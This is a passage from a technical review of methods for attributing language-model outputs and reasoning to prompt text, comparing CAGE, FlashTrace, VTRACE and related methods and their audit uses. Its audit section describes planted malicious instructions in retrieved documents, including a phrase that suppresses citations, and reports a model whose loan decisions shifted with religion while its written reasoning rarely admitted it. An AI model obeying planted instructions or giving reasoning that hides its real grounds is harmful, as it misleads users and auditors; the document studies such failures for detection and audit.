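Now suppose the prompt states the child discount twice, in a price list and in a note below it. Deleting either copy alone doesn't change the answer, because the model can still use the other. Each copy therefore has a removal effect of zero, although deleting both makes the answer wrong.

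The Shapley value, which VTRACE uses to divide credit between image and text, gives the same result in both cases. It averages what an input adds to the output over every possible order of adding the inputs. With two inputs, that is the average of the first two columns of figures:

| | Effect of adding one fact alone | Effect of removing one fact | Shapley value of each fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effects simply add up | 50% | 50% | 50% |
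| The answer needs both facts | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Either fact is enough | 100% | 0% | 50% |

A 50:50 split therefore doesn't show what would happen if one of the facts were missing. Singal and Michailidis borrow a more extreme example, in which 100 fishermen overfish a lake, though overfishing by any ten would be enough to kill the fish. The fish would still die if one fisherman, or even 90, were removed, but the Shapley value assigns each fisherman a hundredth of the responsibility for the loss.

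Researchers disagree about whether such scores should add up. Singal and Michailidis treat this as a basic requirement. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, reject it for causal effects, partly because of cases where two inputs are multiplied. Let y = ab, with a and b both starting at 2. If a rises to 3 and b to 5, y rises by 11, and a standard method whose scores do add up credits a with about 3.5. If b rises to 100 instead, the same method credits a with about 51, even though a still rises only from 2 to 3. They call this misleading and propose averaging over other values of b. But raising a did matter more when b was 100, so the larger credit is misleading only if a reader takes it to be a property of a alone.

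Redundant facts cause a more practical problem for recursive attribution. Suppose CAGE gets its direct scores from deletions, and deleting either copy of the discount lowers the log-probability of the "$20" sentence by only 0.02, while deleting a formatting instruction lowers it by 0.16. Normalising then gives the formatting instruction 80% of the credit and each copy of the discount 10%. An auditor would have seen from the small raw scores that something was missing, but can't see this from the shares.

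### Removing an industry

Economists also apply hypothetical extraction, which Los, Timmer and de Vries used on exports, to whole industries. If we remove the mines from the coal and steel economy and recompute it, steel output falls from 200 to 180 because the mines no longer buy any steel. Total value added falls from 220 to 126. This loss of 94 consists of the mines' own value added of 80 and the 14 that the steelworks earned by supplying them.

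Deleting the steelworks instead leaves coal output of 40 and value added of 32, a loss of 188. The two losses add up to 282, but the economy's total value added is 220. The extra 62 is the value added in the goods that the two industries sell each other, which is lost in both calculations.

The calculation accounts for the steelworks losing the mines as a customer, but barely for losing them as a supplier. In it, the steelworks still make 180 of steel, presumably with imported coal. If they couldn't get any, both industries would stop and the loss would be the full 220. Los and Timmer read such results as upper limits, which makes sense for exports, where a country loses customers. But when an industry loses a supplier it can't replace, the damage can be larger than the calculated loss.

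### Small changes and large ones

For small changes, the sales figures are a better guide. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that in an efficient economy, a small rise in one producer's productivity raises total output by

d log Y = λ × d log A

where A is the producer's productivity, Y is total output, and λ is the producer's sales divided by GDP. Coal has sales of 100 in an economy with a GDP of 220, so mining 1% more productively raises total output by about 0.45%. For steel, the figure is 0.91%.

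In the five-node example, r1 has sales of 60 for every 100 of final output, so its λ is 0.60, which is also its entry in the total-requirements matrix. The scores of intermediates overlap when we use them to divide the output, but each is a valid prediction of the effect of a small improvement at that node. For a primary input, λ is its share of total income, so 1% more of p1 would raise output by about 0.54%.

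Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, explain why Hulten's theorem stops working for large changes. Walmart and the electricity industry each had sales of roughly 4% of American GDP, so the theorem predicts the same loss of output if either becomes slightly less productive. But a severe failure of the electricity supply would do far more damage than one at Walmart, because shoppers can go to other stores, while factories can't easily replace electricity.

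The loss depends on how easily other inputs can replace the missing one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if production needs inputs in fixed proportions and infinite if one input can fully replace another. The table below applies standard formulas to an output that takes 54% of its value from p1 and 46% from p2:

| Cut in p1 | Perfect substitutes | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 | Fixed proportions |
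|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.54% | 0.54% | 0.54% | 1% |
| 50% | 27% | 31% | 35% | 50% |
| 100% | 54% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The share predicts the effect of complete removal only when the inputs are perfect substitutes. With fixed proportions, it is wrong even for a 1% cut in p1, because the leftover p2 can't be used without p1. Leontief's own model assumes fixed proportions, so even in that model, a 54% share for p1 doesn't mean that 46% of the output would survive without it.

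Baqaee and Farhi also show how to improve the estimate without modelling the whole economy. When an input that is hard to replace becomes scarce, its price rises so much that its share of sales goes up. To a second-order approximation, the loss is the size of the shock times the input's average share before and after the shock. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, allowing for the change in oil's share raised the estimated loss from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

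They add that whole sectors are usually hard to replace, while firms within a sector can often replace one another. Prompts are probably similar, in that different facts tend to complement each other and repeated statements of one fact substitute for each other. If so, a fact's share would usually understate the effect of deleting every mention of it and overstate the effect of deleting one.

### Keeping the reasoning or writing it again

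When we delete something from a language model's prompt, we also have to decide whether to keep the original reasoning trace or have the model generate a new one. Deleting "children pay half" from the ticket prompt hardly affects the answer if we keep the trace, but the model may charge the child full price if it reasons again. Only generating a new trace lets us measure how the deletion affects the answer by changing the reasoning.

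Recursive attribution estimates that total effect by combining direct effects, each measured with the trace fixed. This is exact in a linear system, but in a real trace the model may respond to a deletion in ways that can't be determined from the original text. For example, it may assume a child discount anyway or detect that a price is missing. A small effect in a new run can therefore mean that the model reached the same answer another way.

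Regenerating the trace also takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results. The model samples its tokens, so one new run could differ from the original by chance, and researchers therefore compare many runs. Even with 100 runs in each condition, a change from 50% to 60% correct is hard to distinguish from chance, because the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of experiment on the same traces. They picked ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

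To measure a sentence's total effect, they went back to the point just before it and had the model write the rest 100 times. They compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. The model often wrote much the same sentence again, which is little evidence of whether the sentence mattered, so they counted only the runs in which the new sentence had a different meaning.

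Removing a sentence that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had a larger effect than removing one that recalled a fact or did a calculation. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, ranked calculations highest. The rankings probably differ because the model would have done most of those calculations anyway once it had chosen a plan. A calculation can therefore supply most of the content of an answer and still have a small removal effect.

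One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by assuming that each of the five base-16 digits needs four binary digits, which gives 20, but the leading 6 needs only three, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal. Its chance of reaching the right answer, which had been falling for several sentences, then rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately doesn't reveal this rise, because the sentence only starts the calculation.

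To measure direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues kept the trace and blocked all attention to one sentence at a time, then measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. The direct and total effects were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider these figures substantial, given that the measures cover different effects and the resampling is noisy. Still, direct effects alone are a poor substitute for regenerating the trace, at least over longer distances. A natural test of recursive attribution would be to sum the direct effects over all paths before comparing them with the total effects.

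They also acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle redundancy. If two earlier sentences would each have led to the same conclusion, replacing one may have little effect.

### One deletion per step

Regenerating a trace of that length from every sentence takes 14,400 runs, or roughly 30 million new tokens if half the trace remains on average. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, ICML 2026 workshop) proposes AttriCoT, a method that needs much less computation. It keeps the trace fixed and uses one forward pass for each unit of text, such as a sentence, in the prompt, trace and answer. The same trace takes about 150 passes, none of which generates text.

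AttriCoT fits a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes. For each generated unit t, the equation is

S_t = γ_t + Σ α_st × (1 if prompt unit s is present) + Σ β_kt × (1 if earlier generated unit k is present) + noise

S_t is the average log-probability of the unit's tokens. The coefficients α and β measure how much each earlier unit raises S_t. To estimate them, AttriCoT deletes one unit at a time, records the log-probabilities of everything that follows, and fits the equations by linear regression. With one deletion per unit and no penalty on the coefficients, each coefficient is the drop in log-probability that the deletion caused.

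Because the equations are linear, they can't represent redundancy or joint necessity. Wei and colleagues tried adding an equal number of runs that delete two units at once, which improved the results of their deletion tests on GSM8K by less than 1%. Pairs of deletions could reveal redundancy only if the equations had terms for combinations of units, which Wei and colleagues mention as a possible extension. This version of AttriCoT would also try only 150 of the 11,175 possible pairs in a text with 150 units.

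In the same tests, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher, depending on the model, than the better of two versions of a masking method adapted from *Thought Anchors*. The tests probably favour AttriCoT, because they delete text and measure the fall in log-probability, which is also how AttriCoT computes its scores.

The scores suggest that models draw on the question again late in their reasoning. The prompt's influence, relative to that of the model's earlier output, started high, fell, and peaked again between halfway and four fifths of the way through. On harder problems, the second peak tended to come later. Wei and colleagues think the models may be checking their answers against the question, but have not yet confirmed this.

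Putting the α and β coefficients into the total-requirements formula would not give total effects, because the left side of each equation is a log-probability, while the right side depends on whether a unit is present. Suppose deleting the child discount lowers the total log-probability of a nearly certain "$20" sentence by 3. The sentence's probability falls to about 5%, so the model would rarely write it. A drop of 6 would lower the probability to about 0.25%. A path sum would treat this effect as twice as large, but the effect on the answer is hardly any larger, because the sentence was already missing from most runs after a drop of 3. Normalising the scores, as CAGE does, doesn't convert a drop in log-probability into a chance that the sentence disappears.

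### Shapley values on a graph

Shapley values, which Bogdan and colleagues list among the earlier ways of scoring steps in a trace, can handle redundancy because they are also based on what happens when several inputs are missing. If three lines repeat a subtotal and the model could copy it from any of them, each gets a third of the credit. An exact calculation has to include every subset of the inputs, about a million for 20 sentences and 10³⁰ for 100, so in practice researchers sample subsets.

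Another weakness of the ordinary Shapley value, when applied to a fixed trace, is that it splits credit between a step and the earlier text that led to it. Once the "$20" sentence and the rule that children pay half are both in the text, they are largely redundant, because the model can read the child's price from the sentence or work it out from the rule. Each would get half of the credit, even though the model wrote the "$20" because of the rule. Such redundancy must be common in reasoning traces, because most steps restate or process something that is still in the text.

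Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, avoid this split by giving credit to links. Their method compares two cases, such as a prompt in which children pay half and one in which they pay full price. A link that is switched on passes the new value of its source to the next node, and a link that is switched off passes the old one. The method then works as follows:

1. Put the links that leave each node in a random order.
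2. Follow them from the source toward the output, switching on each link on the way.
3. Each time the output changes, credit the change to every link on the path just followed.
4. Repeat with other orders and average the results.

In the ticket example, the discount lowers the total from $120 to $100. If the model takes the child's price only from the trace, the link from the rule to the "$20" and the link from the "$20" to the answer each get the full $20 of credit. The credit that enters an intermediate equals the credit that leaves it, like the value passing through an industry. In tests on linear models, Shapley Flow recovered every direct and indirect effect exactly.

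The recursive Shapley value of Singal and Michailidis also gives credit to links, but it first divides the total among the sources. It then divides each node's credit among its outgoing links, based on how much credit the node would have received with some of them switched off. Suppose X2 copies X1, and the output is X1 × X2. When X1 rises from 0 to 1, so does the output. The usual definitions of direct and indirect effects assign zero to both routes, because changing only one factor leaves the product at zero. The recursive Shapley value gives each route half the credit.

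Both methods require knowing how every node would respond to any mixture of old and new inputs. For a table of health measurements, researchers can approximate this with equations. For a reasoning trace, they would have to run the model on texts that contradict themselves, such as a prompt in which children pay full price followed by a trace in which they get a discount. Computing time also rises steeply with the depth of the graph. For a test graph with three layers of seven nodes, Singal and Michailidis needed about 90 seconds to estimate one link's credit from 900 samples, but with five layers they needed about seven hours.

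Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that both methods let credit start only at nodes without incoming links. An intermediate node then gets no credit for anything it contributes itself, just as CAGE gives none to the model's stored knowledge. Their method, DAG-SHAP, is meant to include these contributions. Another remedy is to add sources to the graph, as Wang and colleagues did when they attached a separate noise source to every node in their health data. A researcher could represent stored knowledge the same way.

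A more basic question is whether credit should depend on how the output came about. Singal and Michailidis discuss a standard puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, either rock would break it, and Suzy's arrives first. Their method gives each of them half the credit, even when the graph includes the fact that Suzy's rock hit first. They consider this an advantage because the result depends only on how the throws determine the outcome, not on how finely someone models the steps between. It may be a drawback for an auditor, because if a prompt contains two documents that would each justify a refund and the model relied on only one, an equal split would not show which one.

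## How well do recursive scores perform in tests on language models?

Researchers test attributions indirectly because nobody has a complete record of which parts of a prompt a language model used. They check whether the highest scores fall on text that looks relevant, or they mask the highest-scoring text and measure how much less likely the model's response becomes. CAGE, FlashTrace and VTRACE beat older methods in most of these tests, by margins ranging from almost nothing to a factor of more than 50. Some of these margins probably come from the design of the comparison rather than from tracing paths.

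### What the tests measure

Recovery rate, which Pan and colleagues also used in their pilot study, requires a prompt with marked evidence. It is the share of that evidence that ranks in the top 10% of prompt tokens by score, so it can't reach 100% if the evidence takes up more than 10% of the prompt.

Walker and Ewetz measure attribution coverage on school maths questions with irrelevant sentences inserted. If a prompt has n relevant sentences, each counts as covered when it gets between 0.5/n and 1.5/n of the credit. Coverage is the fraction of relevant sentences that are covered. With four relevant sentences, each needs between 12.5% and 37.5% of the credit to count.

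A method can score well on coverage without distinguishing relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. In Walker and Ewetz's printed example, the two kinds of sentence alternate. Giving every sentence the same credit would cover all the relevant ones and score a perfect 1, while the highest average in their results is 0.635. Coverage also gives a correct attribution a lower score if one sentence mattered much more than the others.

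Deletion tests don't need marked evidence. RISE is the area under the curve that shows how likely the original response remains as researchers mask more of the prompt, usually after rescaling it to run from 1 (full prompt) to 0 (everything masked). A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so lower is better. Here are two invented rankings of the same four-sentence prompt:

| Sentences masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | RISE |
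|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Poor ranking | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.600 |

A second measure, MAS, adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores don't match the fall. After each step, it compares the height of the curve with the fraction of the credit that is still unmasked, and it adds the area of the gap to RISE. If the good ranking gave its sentences 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the credit, MAS would be 0.29. If it gave 25% to each, in the same order, MAS would be 0.50. (The formula that Pan and colleagues print uses the fraction already masked, presumably by mistake.)

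MAS therefore treats shares as predictions of removal effects, and it penalizes correct shares that differ from those effects. If an answer needs two facts, for example, each has a share of 50%, but masking the first makes the curve fall to zero, so MAS records a gap of 0.5 at that step.

Insertion tests start from a fully masked prompt and restore the highest-scoring text first, so a larger area is better.

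### Finding the relevant text

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. For each model, they tested five ways of scoring direct influence, each with and without the path sum. CAGE, which includes the path sum, had better coverage in 17 of the 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%.

Most of that average comes from two of the five base methods, sentence deletion and a variant that substitutes other text. Their gains averaged 87%, while those of the other three averaged 9%. An auditor could also pick a better base method. The best CAGE score for each model improves on the best direct score by 14% to 20% on three models, with no gain on Qwen 3 8B.

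Part of the gain may also come from spreading credit more evenly. CAGE's scores for the prompt are a weighted average of the direct scores for the answer and for the steps behind it. An average of several sets of scores is usually more even than a single set, and more even scores tend to get higher coverage.

Pan and colleagues measured recovery on prompts of 1,024 tokens, using about 100 questions per task that the model had answered correctly. On four versions of variable tracking, FlashTrace recovered 51% to 76% of the evidence, compared with 17% to 25% for the best older method. The gap was much smaller on HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. FlashTrace recovered 38% there, and the best older method recovered 34%.

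FlashTrace's lead in variable tracking disappeared in a later comparison. *DeltaTrace* used the examples that Pan and colleagues released, but measured recovery within the passage alone and counted more than the top 10% of tokens for the longer chains. IFR, the non-recursive method that FlashTrace builds on, recovered 79.4% on average, and FlashTrace with three hops recovered 76.6%. On the two versions where the limit stayed at 10%, IFR recovered 81% and 70%, up from 14% and 25% in the original test. Most of IFR's top-ranked tokens in the original test were presumably in the question and instructions. If so, FlashTrace originally led because it ranked the passage above that text, and it was no better at finding the chain within the passage.

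Recovery also measures agreement with the evidence a person marked, which is not always the evidence the model used. A model may answer a HotpotQA question partly from stored knowledge, and a correct attribution would then give the marked paragraphs less credit.

### Results of the deletion tests

CAGE scored better in all 80 deletion comparisons in the main tables and another 40 in the appendix. The comparisons cover the maths questions, MoreHopQA and a task of copying facts from a list, with 500 prompts in each comparison. On average, the path sum lowered the scores by 11% to 16%, where lower is better. The largest improvement was 37%, and the smallest were negligible, such as a fall from 0.185 to 0.184. Because the comparisons reuse the same models and prompts, they are much weaker evidence than 80 independent comparisons would be.

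The test of CAGE's normalisation and clipping also shows how much the path sum contributes without them. With deletion as the base method, the RISE scores on 100 MoreHopQA prompts were:

| | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scores only | 0.241 | 0.179 |
| Full CAGE | 0.186 | 0.139 |
| Path sum with clipping but no normalisation | 0.212 | 0.183 |
| Path sum with neither | 0.214 | 0.180 |

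On the larger model, the path sum performs no better than the direct scores unless each row adds up to 1. With a base method that combines attention and gradients, all three versions of the path sum scored 0.332 on that model, while the direct scores got 0.335.

FlashTrace's deletion results vary by task. The RISE scores below are for Qwen 3 8B and come from *DeltaTrace*. The scores for IFR and FlashTrace are within about 0.001 of Pan and colleagues' figures.

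| | IFR | FlashTrace | *DeltaTrace* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable tracking (average of four versions) | 0.135 | 0.127 | 0.113 |
| HotpotQA | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MATH | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

FlashTrace's score on HotpotQA was less than half of IFR's (lower is better), but it was only slightly better than IFR's on MATH, a set of competition problems. With Llama 3.1 8B, the margin on MATH was larger, with 0.391 for FlashTrace and 0.435 for IFR. On MAS, IFR did better than FlashTrace in six of the ten synthetic tasks.

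Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six benchmarks of questions about images, including diagrams, college exams and logic puzzles. When VTRACE ranked image patches and question words together, its insertion score was 7.1% higher and its deletion score 18.0% lower than those of the best of seven older methods on each benchmark. For image patches alone, the improvements were 6.8% and 9.3%.

The path sum was the most important part of VTRACE. Without it, the joint insertion score fell from 0.610 to 0.470 and the deletion score rose from 0.187 to 0.273. IFR's average insertion score was about 0.54, so VTRACE's direct scores seem weak on their own, and the path sum makes up for that.

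This test also favors VTRACE, because VTRACE adjusts the balance between image and text using masking runs that measure nearly the same thing as the test. Without this adjustment, its joint deletion score worsened from 0.187 to 0.200, which removed roughly a third of its lead over the older methods.

### What a fixed response can test

Pan and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues keep the original response fixed while they mask the prompt, and Walker and Ewetz also measure how probable the original output remains. For a prompt x and a response made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the log-probability is

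log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + ...

Masking part of x can change every term, but the earlier tokens in each term stay as the model first wrote them. Masking the child discount in the ticket prompt therefore makes "$20" less likely but barely affects "$100". The total drop is the sum of the direct effects on all the tokens, so it doesn't capture the chain researchers want recursive attribution to trace, in which the missing rule changes the subtotal and the new subtotal changes the answer.

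The outcome therefore depends on which tokens the test scores. Suppose the direct shares in the five-node example are drops in log-probability. If the test scores only y, masking p1 has no effect and masking p2 lowers the log-probability by 0.1. A ranking with p2 first then does better than the path sum, which puts p1 first. If the test scores r1, r2 and y together, masking p1 lowers the total log-probability by 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and masking p2 lowers it by 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7. This agrees with the path sum, but adding up the three rows of direct scores would give the same ranking without following any path.

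VTRACE is a partial exception. Masking the prompt leaves the words of the response fixed but changes the internal vectors at their positions, which later tokens attend to. Each of VTRACE's links covers a single attention step, so its paths partly follow these internal routes, which affect the test result. This may be why VTRACE did so much worse without its path sum. CAGE with deletion scores has less to gain from summing over paths, because deleting a sentence already measures its effect through every internal route.

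### Explaining one text and scoring another

Pan and colleagues' test measures the probability of the whole response, including both the reasoning and the answer. FlashTrace's hops bring reasoning tokens into the text being explained, but for the older methods, they average the scores of the answer tokens only, so those methods explain just a short answer.

The largest gap in the paper is on Aider, a set of 133 Python exercises, where FlashTrace had a RISE score of 0.013 and two versions of IFR had 0.707 and 0.710. Most of this gap is probably due to a difference in how much of the output each method explains. According to Pan and colleagues, the IFR versions explain only the final line of code, while FlashTrace explains all of the code, which is also what the test covers. A final line that returns a result may depend mostly on the code above it and hardly at all on the user's instructions.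 Running IFR on every line and averaging the scores would have been a fairer comparison. The result supports explaining a long output all at once, but it is not evidence that tracing through intermediate steps helps.

On MoreHopQA, FlashTrace scored practically the same with no hops as with one. With no hops, it explains only the answer, as IFR does, so the mismatch doesn't account for its improvement over IFR's 0.146. Neither do the reasoning tokens or the recursion. The improvement may come from adding up the tokens' vectors before scoring them.

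Better evidence for recursion comes from the much slower version that traces every reasoning token separately, using IFR. It scored 0.116 on RISE and 0.193 on MAS, compared with 0.128 and 0.205 for FlashTrace and 0.146 and 0.228 for IFR without recursion. But recursion also adds the reasoning tokens to the text being explained, and that difference could account for some or all of the gain.

*DeltaTrace* provides some evidence of how much the choice of target matters. Its non-recursive method divides up nearly the same drop in log-probability that the test measures. It had the lowest RISE score on 10 of 13 tasks, and its score on MATH was a third lower than FlashTrace's. In a separate HotpotQA test with the full response as the target, the relevance propagation method AttnLRP placed every supporting fact in the top 30% for 42 of 48 questions. IFR did so for 41 and FlashTrace for 36. With so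 few questions, the order could easily change, but there is no sign that recursion helped.

CAGE's wins may have a similar explanation. Walker and Ewetz don't specify whether their deletion tests measure the sentence being explained or the whole response. In the maths questions, they explain only the final sentence. With deletion as the base method, a direct score is the drop in that sentence's log-probability when one prompt sentence is removed. If the test measured the same thing, the direct ranking would produce the largest possible drop at the first step, and CAGE's 21% to 26% reduction in RISE would be hard to achieve. The test therefore probably includes the reasoning, which the direct scores leave out. Comparing CAGE with the average of the direct scores for all generated sentences would show whether the path sum adds anything beyond including the reasoning.

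There is little independent evidence on these methods. Yuan and colleagues, who have a rival method, found that FlashTrace had the best joint insertion score of the seven older methods on all six benchmarks. *DeltaTrace* also comes from a rival group, although both it and FlashTrace have authors at the Harbin Institute of Technology. Nobody outside the original team appears to have repeated the CAGE tests or compared CAGE, FlashTrace and VTRACE on the same task.

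### Small models and selected cases

The main tests used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in any test was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen in CAGE's normalisation test. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. Companies with leading closed models mostly don't publish their parameter counts. CAGE's gain with deletion scores was about the same on the 14B model (22%) as on the 8B one (23%), but the difference in size between those two models is small compared with the gap to the models people now use.

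The responses were also short. Yuan and colleagues capped them at 2,048 tokens, and many of the traces in FlashTrace's tests had only a few hundred. Direct attribution should have the most trouble with long traces, so tests on short ones may understate the benefit of recursion. Such tests may also miss errors that build up over many links.

Pan and colleagues kept only correct answers because the reasoning behind a wrong one may be flawed. But an auditor will often want to explain a wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues kept both correct and incorrect answers, and VTRACE's lead in joint deletion was 18% on the correct ones and 12% on the incorrect ones.

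Real failures are harder to study than selected benchmark questions. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to study why a model chose a wrong token over a better one. They collected 926 failures in instruction following, maths, coding and agent tasks. The agent transcripts averaged over 12,000 tokens. Only about one in five failures were clean cases, meaning that the failure began at an identifiable token and replacing that token put the model back on a correct course. Even among these, they found attribution informative in only some cases. Their computing resources limited them to models below 8 billion parameters.

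### A fairer test

A fair test of recursion would change nothing else. Tang and colleagues come closest in their tests of Tokengeist, which run the same base method with and without recursion. They also avoid deletion curves. Their benchmark has 3,970 claims from 685 conversations, and for each claim a graph of the earlier turns that it depends on. With the two strongest attention-based methods, recursion raised the F1 score for links by 23 to 44 points. (F1 combines the fraction of reported links that are correct with the fraction of correct links that the method reports, on a scale of 0 to 100.)

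Recursion has a built-in advantage on this benchmark. Direct attribution reports at most three turns by default and can't report links between earlier turns, while the average graph for the customer-service conversations is nearly seven links deep. Reporting more turns doesn't raise F1 by itself, though, because wrong links lower it. A more basic limitation is that language models drew the reference graphs, and people checked samples and disputed cases. The graphs show where the information in a claim can be found, but the model may have used only part of that information.

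To test what the model used, researchers would have to change the prompt and let the model reason again. Changing a fact is better than masking it, because the prompt still reads naturally and the correct new answer is known. If "children pay half" becomes "children pay a quarter", the total in the ticket example should change from $100 to $90. Researchers could change each sentence in a prompt this way, generate several dozen new responses, and count how often the final answer changes compared with new responses to the original prompt. FlowTracer's masking test also had the model write new text, but did not compare it with new responses to the original prompt.

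They could then check how well three rankings predict those counts: the direct scores for the answer alone, the average of the direct scores for the whole response, and the path sum. All three can use the same base scores, so if the path sum predicts best, the paths must contain useful information. With 100 questions, ten changes per question and 50 responses per change, the test would take 50,000 responses, plus 5,000 for the original prompts. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 55 million tokens, which is practical for models of the size these papers tested.

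## What can an audit of model reasoning conclude from the shares?

Suppose a bank's language model rejects a loan application and the applicant complains. An auditor may want to know which document the rejection came from, whether the applicant's religion affected it, or whether the model used the reasoning it wrote down. Shares help mainly with the first question. To answer the other two, the auditor has to change the religion or the written reasoning and let the model continue, to see whether the decision changes.

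| Audit question | What answers it | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Which document did the wrong content come from? | A share | The direct scores are sound, and later steps used each intermediate in roughly constant proportions. |
| Would the answer have been right without that document? | A removal effect | The auditor removes every document that could have caused the error alone, and the model reasons again. |
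| Did a forbidden attribute influence the decision? | The effect of changing the attribute | Nothing else in the prompt changes, and there are enough runs to rule out chance. |
| Did the model use its written reasoning? | Neither a prompt sentence's share nor its removal effect, but the effect of editing the reasoning | The edited step has one clear consequence for the answer. |

### Finding the document behind a wrong answer

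Security researchers already use attribution to find text that an attacker has planted in a model's context. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, present a tool that reports the K passages that contributed most to an answer, with K normally set to 5. It works as follows:

1. Divide the context into at most 2K groups of passages.
2. Score each group by how much it raises the probability of the answer when added to various combinations of the others.
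3. Keep the K best groups, split each in half, and repeat until every group is a single passage.

TracLLM bases its scores on Shapley values but averages only the largest 20% of each group's contributions. If an attack needs two passages, adding one has an effect only when the other is already there, and an ordinary average would dilute that effect. TracLLM then takes the highest score from this method and two simpler ones. The results can rank suspect passages, but they aren't shares because they don't add up to a meaningful total.

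In one test, the researchers hid five copies of a malicious instruction in documents of about 11,000 words. With Llama 3.1 8B, 94% of the passages TracLLM reported were malicious, and it found 77% of the malicious passages. Some copies ran across two passages, so the five passages it reported couldn't include every malicious one. Deleting one passage at a time found only 13%, because the other copies still produced the same answer.

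A much simpler method, which gives the model each passage alone, matched TracLLM's accuracy in this test and took 4 seconds instead of 404. But when an attack needed two passages together, TracLLM found 95% of them, while the simpler method found 14%.

The best evidence that TracLLM finds real causes comes from removing the passages it identifies and running the model again. With three planted instructions, the attack's success rate fell from 77% to 3%. In a test with false documents planted in a search database, the rate fell from 39% to 16%, but the model gave the attacker's answer 9% of the time even without an attack.

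Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM finds all the responsible passages if K is large enough and the answer needs either all of them or any one of them. The proof doesn't cover mixed cases, such as an answer that needs any two of three passages. TracLLM scores the answer directly from the context, so it doesn't show how a planted passage affected the steps of a reasoning trace.

Asking the model to cite its sources takes less compute but is easy to sabotage. In one test, GPT-4o found 88% of the false documents, but only 50% after the researchers added instructions such as "Do not cite this passage."

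All of these methods require the model's exact input, which an auditor may not have. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the AI agent OpenClaw, found that the agent doesn't permanently store the context assembled for each call to the model. An investigator can often use the session transcript to reconstruct the chain from a user's request to an action, but the reconstruction is an interpretation of the records and may miss some of the model's input.

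### Testing for a forbidden attribute

A share can't show whether religion influenced a loan decision, because religion's share can include the influence of other facts in the same sentence, and clipping can hide a negative influence.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, instead compared pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. They tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan files, among other tasks, and looked for attributes that changed decisions but rarely appeared as a reason in the model's reasoning. Each model answered each version once. Random variation should flip decisions equally often in both directions, so they tested whether flips in one direction outnumbered flips in the other.

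Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, it cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. Either trace, read alone, would have looked like an ordinary financial argument.

Changing an attribute can also change other things. An automated check removed 42% of the candidate attributes, mostly to avoid this problem, but some flawed pairs may have passed. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their results as candidates for further audit, not as findings of discrimination.

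An effect of this size is much harder to detect in a single application. If the model approves it about half the time, an auditor would need roughly 1,500 runs of each version before a difference of 3.7 points exceeded two standard errors.

### Testing whether the model used its reasoning

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) separates three properties that we might expect of written reasoning. The reasoning is sufficient if someone who reads it can predict the answer, complete if the prompt adds little further information about the answer, and necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer. The subtotals in the ticket example are sufficient for "$100", but only an experiment can establish necessity, because the model could have worked out the total directly from the prompt without using the subtotals it wrote.

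The cleanest experiments use tasks where every step has one correct value. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four letters through a series of swaps between boxes, replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one, and let the model continue. The two versions of Qwen3 14B followed the wrong arrangement to its logical result 97% and 100% of the time. Without written steps, they did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. The models clearly used their written reasoning here, but they can't do this task without it.

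On easier questions, a reasoning model often settles on an answer early. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) trained classifiers to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its internal vectors partway through a trace. On a general knowledge test, the classifiers could predict the answer much earlier than another model reading the trace could. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at nearly the same rate. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found that models often reach a stable answer in a single step and then keep writing. Stopping at that step shortened traces by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

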